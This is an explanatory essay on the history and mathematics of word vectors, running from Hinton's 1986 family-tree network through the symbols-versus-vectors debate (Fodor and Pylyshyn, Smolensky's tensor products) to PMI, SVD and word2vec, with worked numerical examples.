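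The narrow layers force the network to represent people by features that several of them share, because six units are too few to give each of the 24 people a separate one.

Take the triple (Colin, has-aunt, ?). The input unit for Colin has activity 1, as does the unit for "has-aunt", and the other 34 input units have activity 0. Each unit above the input layer takes the weighted sum of its inputs and squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

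x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Here y_i is the activity of unit i in the layer below, and w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j. When Colin is the input, only his input unit affects the six person units in the second layer, so the six weights from that unit are Colin's embedding. The relation "has-aunt" gets its pattern in the same way.

The central layer is the first to combine the two patterns. A unit there might respond to a person in the youngest generation together with a relation that leads up one generation, and so help to indicate an answer in the middle generation. Colin's aunts are English, female and in the middle generation, but so is his mother Victoria, so the network must also use the difference between "aunt" and "mother". The penultimate layer holds a pattern for the answer, which should activate the output units for both aunts. *Learning Distributed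 Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, by Paccanaro and Hinton, names them as Jennifer and Margaret.

### How errors reach the embeddings

The network starts with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. Hinton trained it with backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) describe the method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, using the family trees as one of their examples, and credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently discovering variants. Hinton told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, that several groups invented backpropagation and that his own group showed it could learn useful representations.

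If y is an output unit's actual activity and d is the desired one, the total error is

E = ½ Σ (y_j − d_j)²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Margaret's output unit has an activity y of 0.3 when it should be on. Hinton counted anything above 0.8 as fully on, so the target is 0.8, and the derivative of the error with respect to the activity is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Multiplying this by the slope of the squeezing function, y(1 − y), gives the derivative with respect to the unit's total input, −0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.105. The derivative is negative, so more input would reduce the error.

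The procedure uses this number, −0.105, in two ways. To find how to change the weight from a lower unit to Margaret's unit, it multiplies the number by the lower unit's activity. If that activity is 0.9, the result is about −0.095, so the weight should increase. To find how the lower unit's activity affects the error, it multiplies −0.105 by the weight on the connection and adds up the products from all 24 output units. Doing this for each unit in the penultimate layer gives the same kind of quantity that the procedure started with at the output layer, so it can repeat the calculation one layer further down.

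At the bottom, the rule for a weight from input unit i to second-layer unit k is

∂E/∂w_ki = (∂E/∂x_k) y_i

For the example about Colin's aunts, y_i is 1 for Colin and 0 for everybody else. The error therefore changes Colin's six weights but not the other 23 people's embeddings. Hinton added up these derivatives over all the training examples before changing any weight, so each sweep adjusted Colin's embedding using all the network's errors on examples about Colin.

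The family trees give five questions about Colin (his father, mother, sister, uncle and aunt) and five about his sister Charlotte. The siblings have the same father, mother, uncles and aunts, so training pushes their embeddings towards patterns with largely the same effects on the layers above. The embeddings become similar because similar facts hold of Colin and Charlotte, although no fact describes the two as similar.

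Each weight change also includes a fraction of the previous change, which speeds up learning. After every sweep, the procedure shrinks all the weights by 0.2%, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. The network learned the training examples in 573 sweeps without this shrinking, but Hinton ran 1,500 sweeps with the shrinking to make the weights easier to interpret.

### Results on the triples left out of training

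In the trees, 104 pairs of a person and a relation have an answer. Eight of these pairs have two answers (Colin has two aunts, for example), so Paccanaro and Hinton count 112 triples in the same trees. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 pairs and kept four for testing. After training, the output units for correct answers always had activities above 0.8 on the training examples, and all other output units were below 0.2.

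Hinton ran the whole procedure twice, starting from different random weights. For the test cases he used a looser standard, counting an answer as correct if the right unit was above 0.5 and every other unit was below 0.5. The network got all four test cases right in one run and three in the other.

The network could not have done this by learning which people appear together. In each test case, the person in the question had never appeared with the correct answer during training but had appeared with other answers, so a method based on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored those other answers. The middle layers must have captured how the relations fit together.

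Four test cases are very few, and the network had been trained on 96% of the facts. Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge that it had trouble generalising when many triples were missing from the training set. Their own later method represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying Colin's vector by the matrix for "has-aunt" should give a vector close to that of an aunt. This method could usually complete all 112 triples after training on 84.

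They also argue that a proper test should include questions with no answer. For example, the tree does not specify a father for Christopher, because he belongs to the oldest generation. Of the 288 possible pairs of a person and a relation, 184 have no answer, and Hinton's 1986 test did not cover them.

### What the units came to represent

With so few units, Hinton could inspect the weights from the 24 people to each of the six units in the second layer. Three were easy to interpret:

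- Unit 1 mainly separated the English people from the Italians.
- Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

The one-hot input contained none of this information. No triple mentions nationality, for instance. Each triple connects either two English people or two Italians, and "nationality" is Hinton's description of the resulting split.

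Most of the other units ignored nationality, so Colin's pattern was very similar to Alfonso's. This is a different kind of similarity from the one between Colin and Charlotte, who share relatives. Colin and Alfonso have no relatives in common, but they occupy the same position in matching trees, and the network could save space by using the same weights for both families. In the test cases it even had a slight tendency to activate the correct person's counterpart in the other family. (The same matching raises the question of whether relations alone could ever determine which family the names refer to.)

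None of the person units encoded sex, which is surprising because it is one of the first features people would list. Hinton's explanation is that the 12 relation words made it redundant. An aunt is female whoever's aunt she is, so the network can get the sex of the answer from the relation without knowing the sex of the first person. One of the six relation units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton thought that if the relations had included "spouse", there would have been more pressure to encode the first person's sex, because it would have helped to predict the answer.

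The network therefore learned the features that helped it answer this set of questions. Hinton noted that in ordinary life, useful features often correspond to things people can observe. Being male, for example, is relevant to family relations and also goes with size and hairiness. He deliberately removed all such clues, which makes the learning more impressive but also means that "generation" in this network is a position in a pattern of parents and children, with no connection to wrinkles or grey hair.

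### Hinton's later account

Hinton now presents the network as an ancestor of large language models. According to the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, it was a "tiny language model from 1985" that unified two theories of meaning. It converted words into features, made the features interact to predict those of the next word, and learned from its errors in predicting that word. The abstract adds that it stored no sentences but could complete ones it had not seen.

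The part about features and relations is well supported. Training on facts of the kind that a semantic network stores produced features that nobody had supplied. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for an online course by DeepLearning.ai, Hinton emphasised that the network can convert a graph of relations into feature vectors, and can also use the vectors to derive further relations that belong in the graph. The results on the held-out triples provide only a little evidence for the second ability.

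The claim that the network stored no sentences is true in the sense that it contained no list of them. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, reports Hinton's estimate that the model had around 1,000 weights. The layer sizes give 576 connections, not counting any weights that set the units' thresholds. Either number is more than enough to memorise 100 facts, so the evidence that the network did more than memorise comes from the test results and the interpretable units.

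"Predicting the next word in a sentence" describes the network less well. The network always received one person and one relation, in separate groups of input units, and always produced a person. It had units for only 24 people and 12 relations. Each person's input embedding was separate from the weights that represented that person at the output. When a question had two answers, the training target included both, whereas a language model learning from text is trained on only the one word that came next.

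The family-tree network was trained on relations that somebody had already extracted. Every training example was a true statement about a family, with the relation labelled and nothing irrelevant in it. Running text also contains relations, but it mixes them with opinions, jokes, pronouns and changes of subject, and it does not mark which words stand in which relation. The experiment showed that a network can learn features from relations once they are available, but not that it can find those relations in ordinary prose.

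In 1986 Hinton was more cautious about language. His paper mostly discusses concepts and propositions, and he warned in a footnote that turning real words into meanings must be far more complex than these simulations, because words such as "bank" are ambiguous and their meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. However, Hinton said in an interview with Galanos (2024) that he had been arguing since the early 1980s for representing words as vectors of activity spread over many feature detectors.

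Buntz also quotes Hinton as saying that the model was meant as a theory of how people learn what words mean, but the 1986 paper calls its learning procedure "highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks". The two statements are compatible if the theory concerns what people learn, not how their brains learn it. Hinton told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has worked out how the brain decides which connections to strengthen. In the same conversation, he called the 1986 demonstration "a very simple toy example".

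The feature and relational theories of meaning fit together in this network as accounts of storage and learning, because it stored features and learned them from relations. But they still conflict over what meaning is. A feature theorist who says that "dog" means something four-legged and able to bark is describing properties that a dog would have whatever other words the language contained. The network's features instead grouped people in ways that helped to predict their relatives, so a relational theorist could accept all of them without abandoning any part of their theory.

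## Whether vectors replaced symbols, and when

Researchers had the main ideas behind word vectors by the 1980s, as Hinton's family-tree network shows, but most language programs relied on symbols and hand-written rules until the early 1990s. Learned word vectors became standard only after 2013. A common version of AI history is therefore too early in saying that vectors replaced symbol manipulation in the 1980s.

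### Language processing from 1980 to 2013

Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that Hinton was working outside the mainstream at the time. Most AI researchers were trying to make machines reason by manipulating sequences of symbols, and most assumed that people would have to build the meanings of words into the machine.

Some neural networks of the time seem to have relied on the same assumption. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power*, also by Wright, describes a network that Jerome Feldman proposed for interpreting sentences such as "John threw a ball for charity". It had separate nodes for "throw" as hurling and as hosting, and for "ball" as a sphere and as a dance. Only the dance node was linked to the charity node, so the hosting interpretation would suppress the other. Wright assumed that a person who knew what the words meant had set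 up the nodes and links.

Manning (2026), in *History of Natural Language Processing*, dates the period of hand-built symbolic systems to 1970–1992, statistical methods to 1993–2012, and neural networks to 2013 onwards. Manning calls language processing and AI "only somewhat entwined fields", which may help explain why a result about neural networks took so long to reach language processing.

The shift to statistical methods began quickly. In 1990 the field's main conferences included very few statistical papers. In 1993 Kenneth Church and others organised a Workshop on Very Large Corpora (collections of text), and Church reports in *What's Happened Since the First SIGDAT Meeting?* that more people came than anyone could have predicted. He later wrote in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), "All we wanted was a seat at the table." The workshop grew into EMNLP, now one of the field's largest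 conferences. Church describes the change as a revival of methods from the 1950s, when Harris and Firth wrote about words and their contexts.

The supply of data had grown since the 1950s, and Manning (2022) attributes the new direction to the abundance of digital text. Collections of text in which people had marked the grammar of each sentence gave programs correct answers to learn from, and government-funded competitions in the United States let researchers compare systems on the same task. Brill and Mooney summarise the new approach as having the computer learn a language from online text instead of having a person explain it.

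These statistical programs still mostly treated words as symbols. A typical one estimated the probability of the next word by counting sequences:

P(sat | the cat) = count("the cat sat") / count("the cat")

A program that counts three-word sequences does not raise its count for "the dog sat" when it reads "the cat sat". A vocabulary of 20,000 words also allows 8 trillion such sequences, most of which no corpus will ever contain. Researchers found partial remedies, such as falling back on counts of shorter sequences. By 1990, latent semantic analysis was already deriving word vectors from counts, but people mainly used it to search documents.

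In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that learned a vector for each word while learning to predict the next word from the previous few. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" could lead it to give a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", because the corresponding words had similar vectors. Unlike Hinton's network, it learned from ordinary prose. It was slow to train, taking around three weeks on 40 processors with about 14 million words of news.

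In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston made the training task easier. Their network only had to distinguish real stretches of Wikipedia text from copies in which a random word had replaced the middle one, so it did not need to calculate a probability for every word in the vocabulary. This let them train on 631 million words. They also shared one set of vectors among several tasks, including labelling parts of speech and identifying who did what to whom, which showed that word vectors could be general-purpose.

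In 2013 a team at Google released word2vec, which simplified the network so much that it could learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Anyone could now train their own vectors or download finished ones, and word vectors soon became the usual starting point for programs that process language.

| Period | Main source of a program's knowledge | Usual representation of a word |
|---|---|---|
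| 1970–1992 | Rules and dictionaries that people wrote | Symbol |
| 1993–2012 | Counts and labelled examples | Symbol |
| From 2013 | Neural-network training on text | Learned vector |

The statement about the 1980s therefore treats two changes as one. In the 1990s, programs began to get their information from text instead of experts, and about twenty years later they began to store information about words as vectors.

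### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The 1980s are a better date for cognitive science, where connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, had become fashionable. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, complained of conferences and new books on it "nearly every day". They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. Their argument has five steps:

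1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Thought is compositional. "John", "loves" and "the girl" contribute roughly the same meaning to both thoughts.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the parts and how they fit together.
4. Activity patterns in a neural network have no such parts. One pattern can only cause another to become more or less active.
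5. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level where it represents the world, although a network could be the hardware on which a Classical mind runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the claim about systematicity by asking the reader to imagine learning English from a huge phrase book. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn think animals don't either, so an animal that can pick out a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square. They admit this is an empirical question on which they are "prepared to bet".

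Compositionality has exceptions, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket". But it explains many inferences. Speakers can infer that a brown cow is brown and is a cow, and that a red square is red and is a square, without learning each case separately.

Fodor and Pylyshyn use two imaginary machines to illustrate what they mean by parts. The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. This one rule lets it infer A from A&B and C from C&D, because each expression contains the one inferred from it. The connectionist machine has a node for A&B that excites a node for A. The node's label in a diagram, "A&B", contains an "A", but the node itself doesn't, and inferring C from C&D requires another connection.

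They deny that distributed representations make a difference. If the pattern for "cup" includes a unit for having a handle, that unit records something about cups, but it is not a part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary".

Hinton's method of using a separate pattern for each role fares no better in their view. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by the features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. Nothing connects John-agent with John-patient, so a network could have one feature without the other, and the method doesn't explain systematicity. It also fails when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate the two, but the network would then need roughly as many features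 as English has sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that a network could just as easily handle only one of the sentences about John and the girl, so connectionism does not explain why people always manage both. Building a network that handles both therefore does not refute their argument. The explanation in step 3 is more vulnerable, because they support it partly by saying that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". Step 4 is also more vulnerable, because a single method for giving activity patterns usable parts would undermine it.

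### Binding roles to fillers

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described such a method, in work that began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John hit Mary", John fills the agent role and Mary fills the patient role. Every filler has a vector and so does every role. To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written f ⊗ r. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

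s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take these invented vectors:

- John = (2, 1)
- Mary = (1, 3)
- agent = (1, 1)
- patient = (1, −1)

Binding John to the agent role gives (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1), or (2, 2, 1, 1). The table leaves out "hit", which would contribute the same to both sentences.

| Sentence | Agent binding | Patient binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John hit Mary | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
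| Mary hit John | (1, 1, 3, 3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

We can find who did the hitting in "John hit Mary" by splitting the sum into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2) and taking the dot product of each pair with the agent vector. This gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. Dividing both by 2, the squared length of the agent vector, gives (2, 1), which is John. The same steps applied to "Mary hit John" give (1, 3), which is Mary.

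Recovery is this simple because the role vectors are at right angles, so the patient's binding contributes nothing to the answer. If the roles were agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0.6, 0.8), the same procedure would return John's vector plus 0.6 times Mary's. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but each role then needs its own extraction vector. For the agent, that vector is (1, −0.75), because its dot product is 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector. Two-dimensional vectors allow only two such roles, so a third role for "hit" would require a third dimension.

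If the role vectors are one-hot, the tensor product copies each filler into its own block of numbers, as in the earlier example with nine numbers. Smolensky showed that nearly all previous ways of storing structures in neural networks were special cases of his method.

In this scheme John has the vector (2, 1) whichever role he fills. A system that can represent "John hit Mary" and can bind either person to either role can therefore also represent "Mary hit John". Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for this kind of explanation.

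Their example with two facts is still a problem if a program only adds up all the bindings. One solution is to use more informative roles. Another is to treat the vector for a whole sentence as the filler of a further role, which allows sentences inside sentences. But the vectors grow quickly. Binding a filler of 300 numbers to a role of 300 numbers produces 90,000 numbers, and binding the result to another such role produces 27 million. Gayler calls a family of methods descended from Smolensky's "vector symbolic architectures". Many of them keep the result the same length as the original vectors, but they recover the fillers only approximately.

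### The reply that this is still symbol processing

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a system of structured symbols out of a network, they have not offered an alternative to the Classical view. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, made a similar argument against Smolensky, claiming that Smolensky's vectors encode Classical trees.

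Fodor and McLaughlin had earlier raised a different objection. They required a Classical constituent to be present whenever the whole expression is, and John's vector (2, 1) does not appear in (3, 1, 4, −2) because every number in the sum mixes John with Mary. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, takes their main worry to be that absent parts cannot cause anything, so no process could respond to them.

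The worked example suggests otherwise. Reversing the sign of the second and fourth numbers turns (3, 1, 4, −2), the vector for "John hit Mary", into (3, −1, 4, 2), the vector for "Mary hit John". The same operation swaps the agent and patient in any sentence of this form, because it turns the agent vector into the patient vector and vice versa. It never extracts John or Mary. Aydede also discusses an experiment in which David Chalmers trained a network to convert vectors for active sentences directly into vectors for passive ones.

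Philosophers disagree about whether such a system is an alternative to symbols or a version of them. Tim van Gelder argued that it is incompatible with the Classical view, because Classical theorists are committed to storing the parts explicitly. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, also used Smolensky's work to argue that a network can be systematic without implementing a Classical system. Aydede thinks explicit storage was never essential to the Classical view. He argues that a network satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition if its representations have structure and its operations respond to that structure, which makes it a new kind of Classical system.

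Aydede's reading fits the definition better, but it makes the Classical view easier to satisfy and so less informative. Smolensky wanted more than an implementation because a network that merely ran symbolic rules might be faster and survive hardware faults, but would be "just as brittle". He wanted many small constraints to act on the vectors at once, with symbolic rules approximately describing the outcome.

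Tensor products also keep the usual advantage of vectors. Sentences with similar words get similar vectors, so a network can generalise between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that almost any theory can define a distance between representations, and that the interesting question is whether it is the right one. Learned word vectors have since provided distances that match people's judgements of similarity fairly well, which nobody had shown in 1988.

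### Symbols and vectors in language models

A large language model uses both symbols and vectors. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each with its number on the list. These numbers are symbols in the strict sense, because any other numbering would work equally well. The model looks up a vector for each token and does all further processing on vectors, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. It then produces a probability for every token on the list, and the program uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

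Hinton has said that the brain contains only big vectors of neural activity and that "There's no symbols in there." The middle layers of a language model similarly work with vectors, but the model's input and output are discrete tokens.

The vectors in between might still have symbolic structure. McCoy (2025) sets out the hypothesis that trained networks organise their vectors as tensor products even though nobody designed them to. To test it, researchers fit a set of role and filler vectors to a network's internal vectors and see how closely the sums of bindings match. In 2019, McCoy, Smolensky and two colleagues found a good match for small networks that had learned to reproduce sequences of digits. For four networks that encoded natural sentences, however, adding word vectors and ignoring their order matched nearly as well as the sums of bindings did. Those networks were much simpler than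 today's language models, so the results are weak evidence about how current models represent structure.

Current models have no difficulty with "John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John", which shows that a system working on vectors can be systematic in practice. This doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted the design of the system to guarantee systematicity. Language models learn from text by people who are already systematic, and the same design trained on phrase-book sentences might learn to handle some sentences but not others built from the same words.

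Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), argue that human concepts are points in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. They offer this as a way to unify earlier theories, including symbolic ones. Distances between vectors can explain why people are quicker to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. Tensor products and their descendants can represent logic, trees and complete programming languages. Piantadosi and colleagues intend their proposal as a claim about the mind's representations and procedures, not only about how the brain implements them.

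They compare this with the way programmers add fractions on a computer that has only whole numbers. The programmer stores 1/2 as the pair (1, 2) and 1/3 as (1, 3), and defines addition as (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). The sum is then (5, 6), or 5/6. The first number in each pair is a numerator only because the operations treat it as one. In the same way, vectors can function as symbols if the operations on them follow the right pattern.

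Engineers used to write symbolic entries for what words mean, and since 2013 they have mostly used learned vectors instead, so "replaced" is accurate for that part of the history. For symbolic structure in general, "absorbed" is closer, because vectors can carry that structure and language models still take in and produce discrete tokens. But Piantadosi and colleagues argue mainly about what vectors can do in principle, and they do not claim that any existing model is the right account of human concepts. Smolensky proved that a network can store and recover symbolic structures exactly, but his proof leaves open whether a trained language model or a brain does it that way.

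## Learning word vectors from the company words keep

To turn the distributional hypothesis into an algorithm, a programmer has to decide what counts as a context and how to convert a record of contexts into vectors.

### Counting contexts

Most methods use a window of neighbouring words. With a window of two words on each side, "weighed" in "the vet weighed our old cat" is paired with "the", "vet", "our" and "old". The program moves the window through the whole text and counts how often each pair occurs. The counts go into a co-occurrence matrix, a table with a row for each word and a column for each context.

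The choice of context affects which words come out as similar. A narrow window mostly groups words that could replace each other, such as "vet" and "doctor". If the context is a whole passage, "vet" may come out closer to "leash", because both appear in passages about pets.

Tables of words and their contexts are very large. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) used a two-word window on the English Wikipedia. They kept 189,533 words and used the same words as contexts, so their table had about 36 billion cells, most of them empty.

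A much smaller, invented example has 40 word-context pairs, made from four words and two contexts, "pet" and "road". "Cat" occurs 8 times with "pet" and twice with "road". "Dog" occurs 6 times with "pet" and 4 times with "road". "Car" and "truck" each occur once with "pet" and 9 times with "road".

### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts give too much influence to common contexts. "Road" accounts for 24 of the 40 pairs, so even "dog" occurs with it fairly often, and the count vectors for "dog" and "car" have a cosine of 0.64. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced to language processing in 1990, compares each count with what chance would produce:

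PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] = log [#(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c))]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times word w occurs with context c, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for that row and column, and |D| is the total number of pairs. "Cat" accounts for 10 of the 40 pairs and "pet" for 16, so by chance they would occur together 10 × 16 / 40 = 4 times. They occur together 8 times, twice as often, which gives log₂ 2 = 1. "Cat" occurs with "road" twice, compared with the 6 times expected by chance, which gives log₂ (1/3) = −1.58.

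| Word | Count with "pet" | Count with "road" | PMI vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 2 | (1, −1.58) |
| dog | 6 | 4 | (0.58, −0.58) |
| car | 1 | 9 | (−2, 0.58) |
| truck | 1 | 9 | (−2, 0.58) |

The PMI vectors separate animals from vehicles more clearly than the counts do:

| Pair | Cosine of the counts | Cosine of the PMI vectors |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| cat and car | 0.35 | −0.75 |
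| dog and car | 0.64 | −0.88 |
| car and truck | 1 | 1 |

The vectors for "cat" and "dog" are similar because both words occur with "pet" more often than chance predicts and with "road" less often. None of the 40 pairs contains both "cat" and "dog".

"Car" and "truck" have identical vectors, so a program with only this table would treat them as synonyms. Adding "cargo" as a third context would probably separate them, and a realistic table has many thousands of contexts.

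Most pairs of words never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. A common solution, called positive PMI, replaces every negative value with 0. Levy and Goldberg suggest that this loses little useful information, because people readily associate "Canada" with "snow" but seldom think of "desert" as a word that doesn't go with "Canada". They note that grammar is an exception, since verbs resemble each other partly in how rarely they follow words like "the".

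PMI also exaggerates the importance of rare words. If two words each occur only once in a million pairs, and in the same pair, their PMI is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20. This is the highest value possible in such a text, even though the pairing could easily be a coincidence. Levy and Goldberg left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

### Fewer dimensions and latent semantic analysis

A row of 189,533 numbers is an awkward word vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to shorten it. It finds the single direction that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In symbols, it writes the table as a product of three matrices:

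M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the directions, the numbers in Σ are their strengths, and each row of UΣ gives one word's coordinates. Keeping only the d strongest directions approximates the table with the smallest total squared error possible using d numbers per word.

For the PMI table above, the strongest direction is roughly (0.88, −0.47). Taking the dot product of each word's vector with this direction gives 1.6 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for both "car" and "truck". These four numbers retain about 90% of the table's total squared value. They place the words on a dimension that runs from road words to pet words, although nobody labelled it. Reducing each vector to one number loses some detail, so converting cat's 1.6 back into two numbers gives (1.4, −0.8) instead of the original (1, −1.58).

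The loss can be useful. Suppose a text mentions "doctor" near "clinic" but never near "hospital", and "physician" near "hospital" but never near "clinic". In the full table, these contexts add nothing to the similarity between "doctor" and "physician". But if many other words occur with both "clinic" and "hospital", SVD will tend to combine the two columns into one dimension, and "doctor" and "physician" will have similar values on it.

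Latent semantic analysis applies SVD to a table of words and passages. Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais reported its best-known test in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997). They used about 30,000 encyclopedia articles, containing 4.6 million words, and reduced each word to around 300 dimensions. They gave the model 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question had four options, and the model chose the one with the highest cosine to the word in the question. It got 64.4% right, close to the 64.5% average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

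Landauer and Dumais also varied the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, the score was about 53% with 300 dimensions but only about 16% when the dimensions weren't reduced. The counts were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the compression. The test is fairly forgiving, since the model only had to rank four options. Matching the applicants' average also doesn't show that the applicants learned English the way the model did.

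The logarithm in PMI helps with compression too, as Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They assume that words have attributes, such as being royal or feminine, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Suppose that sharing one attribute makes two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, and sharing another makes it three times as often. Words that share both then occur together six times as often. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add (in base 2, 1 + 1.58 = 2.58). SVD also adds up contributions from separate dimensions, so with logarithms it needs only about one dimension per attribute. With the raw ratios, it needs extra dimensions for combinations of attributes. In tests on Wikipedia, vectors based on the logarithms completed analogies more accurately than those based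 on the raw ratios.

### How word2vec learns

Word2vec gets similar vectors without ever building the table. Its most popular version, skip-gram, goes through the text one word at a time and learns to predict the words nearby. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in the middle of the window and one for when it is a context. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, start from this formula for the probability of context c given word w:

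p(c | w) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

The sum runs over every context word c′ in the vocabulary, which may contain between 100,000 and 10 million words, so calculating it at every step is too slow. Mikolov and colleagues replaced the prediction with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair, the program draws k random context words n₁ to n_k and learns to tell the real context from the random ones. It adjusts the vectors to increase

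log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · n_k)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the squeezing function that Hinton's family-tree network also used. The model treats σ(w · c) as the probability that a pair came from the text. The first term rewards a high probability for the real pair, and the others reward low probabilities for the random pairs.

As an invented example, suppose the program has just read "cat" near "pet" and has drawn "road" as its one random word. The current vectors are cat = (1, 1), pet = (1, −1) and road = (−1, 1), where the last two are context vectors. Both dot products with "cat" are 0, and σ(0) = 0.5, so the model gives both pairs an even chance of being real. The correct values are 1 and 0, which makes both errors 0.5 in size. With a step size of 0.2, the program makes three changes:

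- cat moves by 0.2 × (0.5 × pet − 0.5 × road) = (0.2, −0.2), to (1.2, 0.8)
- pet moves by 0.2 × 0.5 × cat = (0.1, 0.1), to (1.1, −0.9)
- road moves by −0.2 × 0.5 × cat = (−0.1, −0.1), to (−1.1, 0.9)

The dot product of "cat" and "pet" is now 0.6, so the model gives the real pair a probability of 0.65. The probability for "cat" and "road" has fallen to 0.35. The errors are smaller, so another step on the same words would change the vectors less.

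When the program later reads "dog" near "pet", it moves the vector for "dog" towards "pet" too. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" tend to become similar because they move towards the same contexts, even though no step compares the two words. Levy and Goldberg found this explanation intuitive but knew of no formal proof that the method brings similar words together.

Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real pair worked well for small collections of text, and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew each random word with a probability proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. They also skipped most occurrences of very common words, since seeing "France" near "the" reveals little about France. They skipped each occurrence of a word of frequency f with probability 1 − √(t/f), where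 t is typically 0.00001. If "the" makes up 5% of a text, about 99% of its occurrences are skipped. In one comparison, skipping common words cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 without making the vectors less accurate.

### Prediction and counting lead to the same table

Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram with negative sampling is closely related to PMI. Write x for the dot product w · c. Over the whole text, the program sees the real pair #(w, c) times. If it draws random contexts in proportion to their frequency, it also produces the same pair by chance about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times. The part of the objective that depends on x is therefore

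#(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · (#(w) · #(c) / |D|) · log σ(−x)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to x is zero:

#(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · (#(w) · #(c) / |D|) · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = e^x, the solution is

w · c = log [#(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the example with 40 pairs, "cat" and "pet" occur together 8 times. With k = 1, random sampling produces the same pair about 4 times, so about two-thirds of the cat–pet pairs in the training data are real. The best value for σ(x) is therefore 2/3, which makes x = ln 2 = 0.69. This is the PMI from the table, in natural logarithms instead of base 2. With k = 5 there are about 20 random pairs, and the best x falls by ln 5 to −0.92.

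Multiplying the matrix of word vectors by the matrix of context vectors gives all these dot products. Factorising a table means finding two matrices whose product is that table, so word2vec implicitly factorises the table of PMI values minus log k. Training a network by prediction therefore yields nearly the same information as Harris's record of environments.

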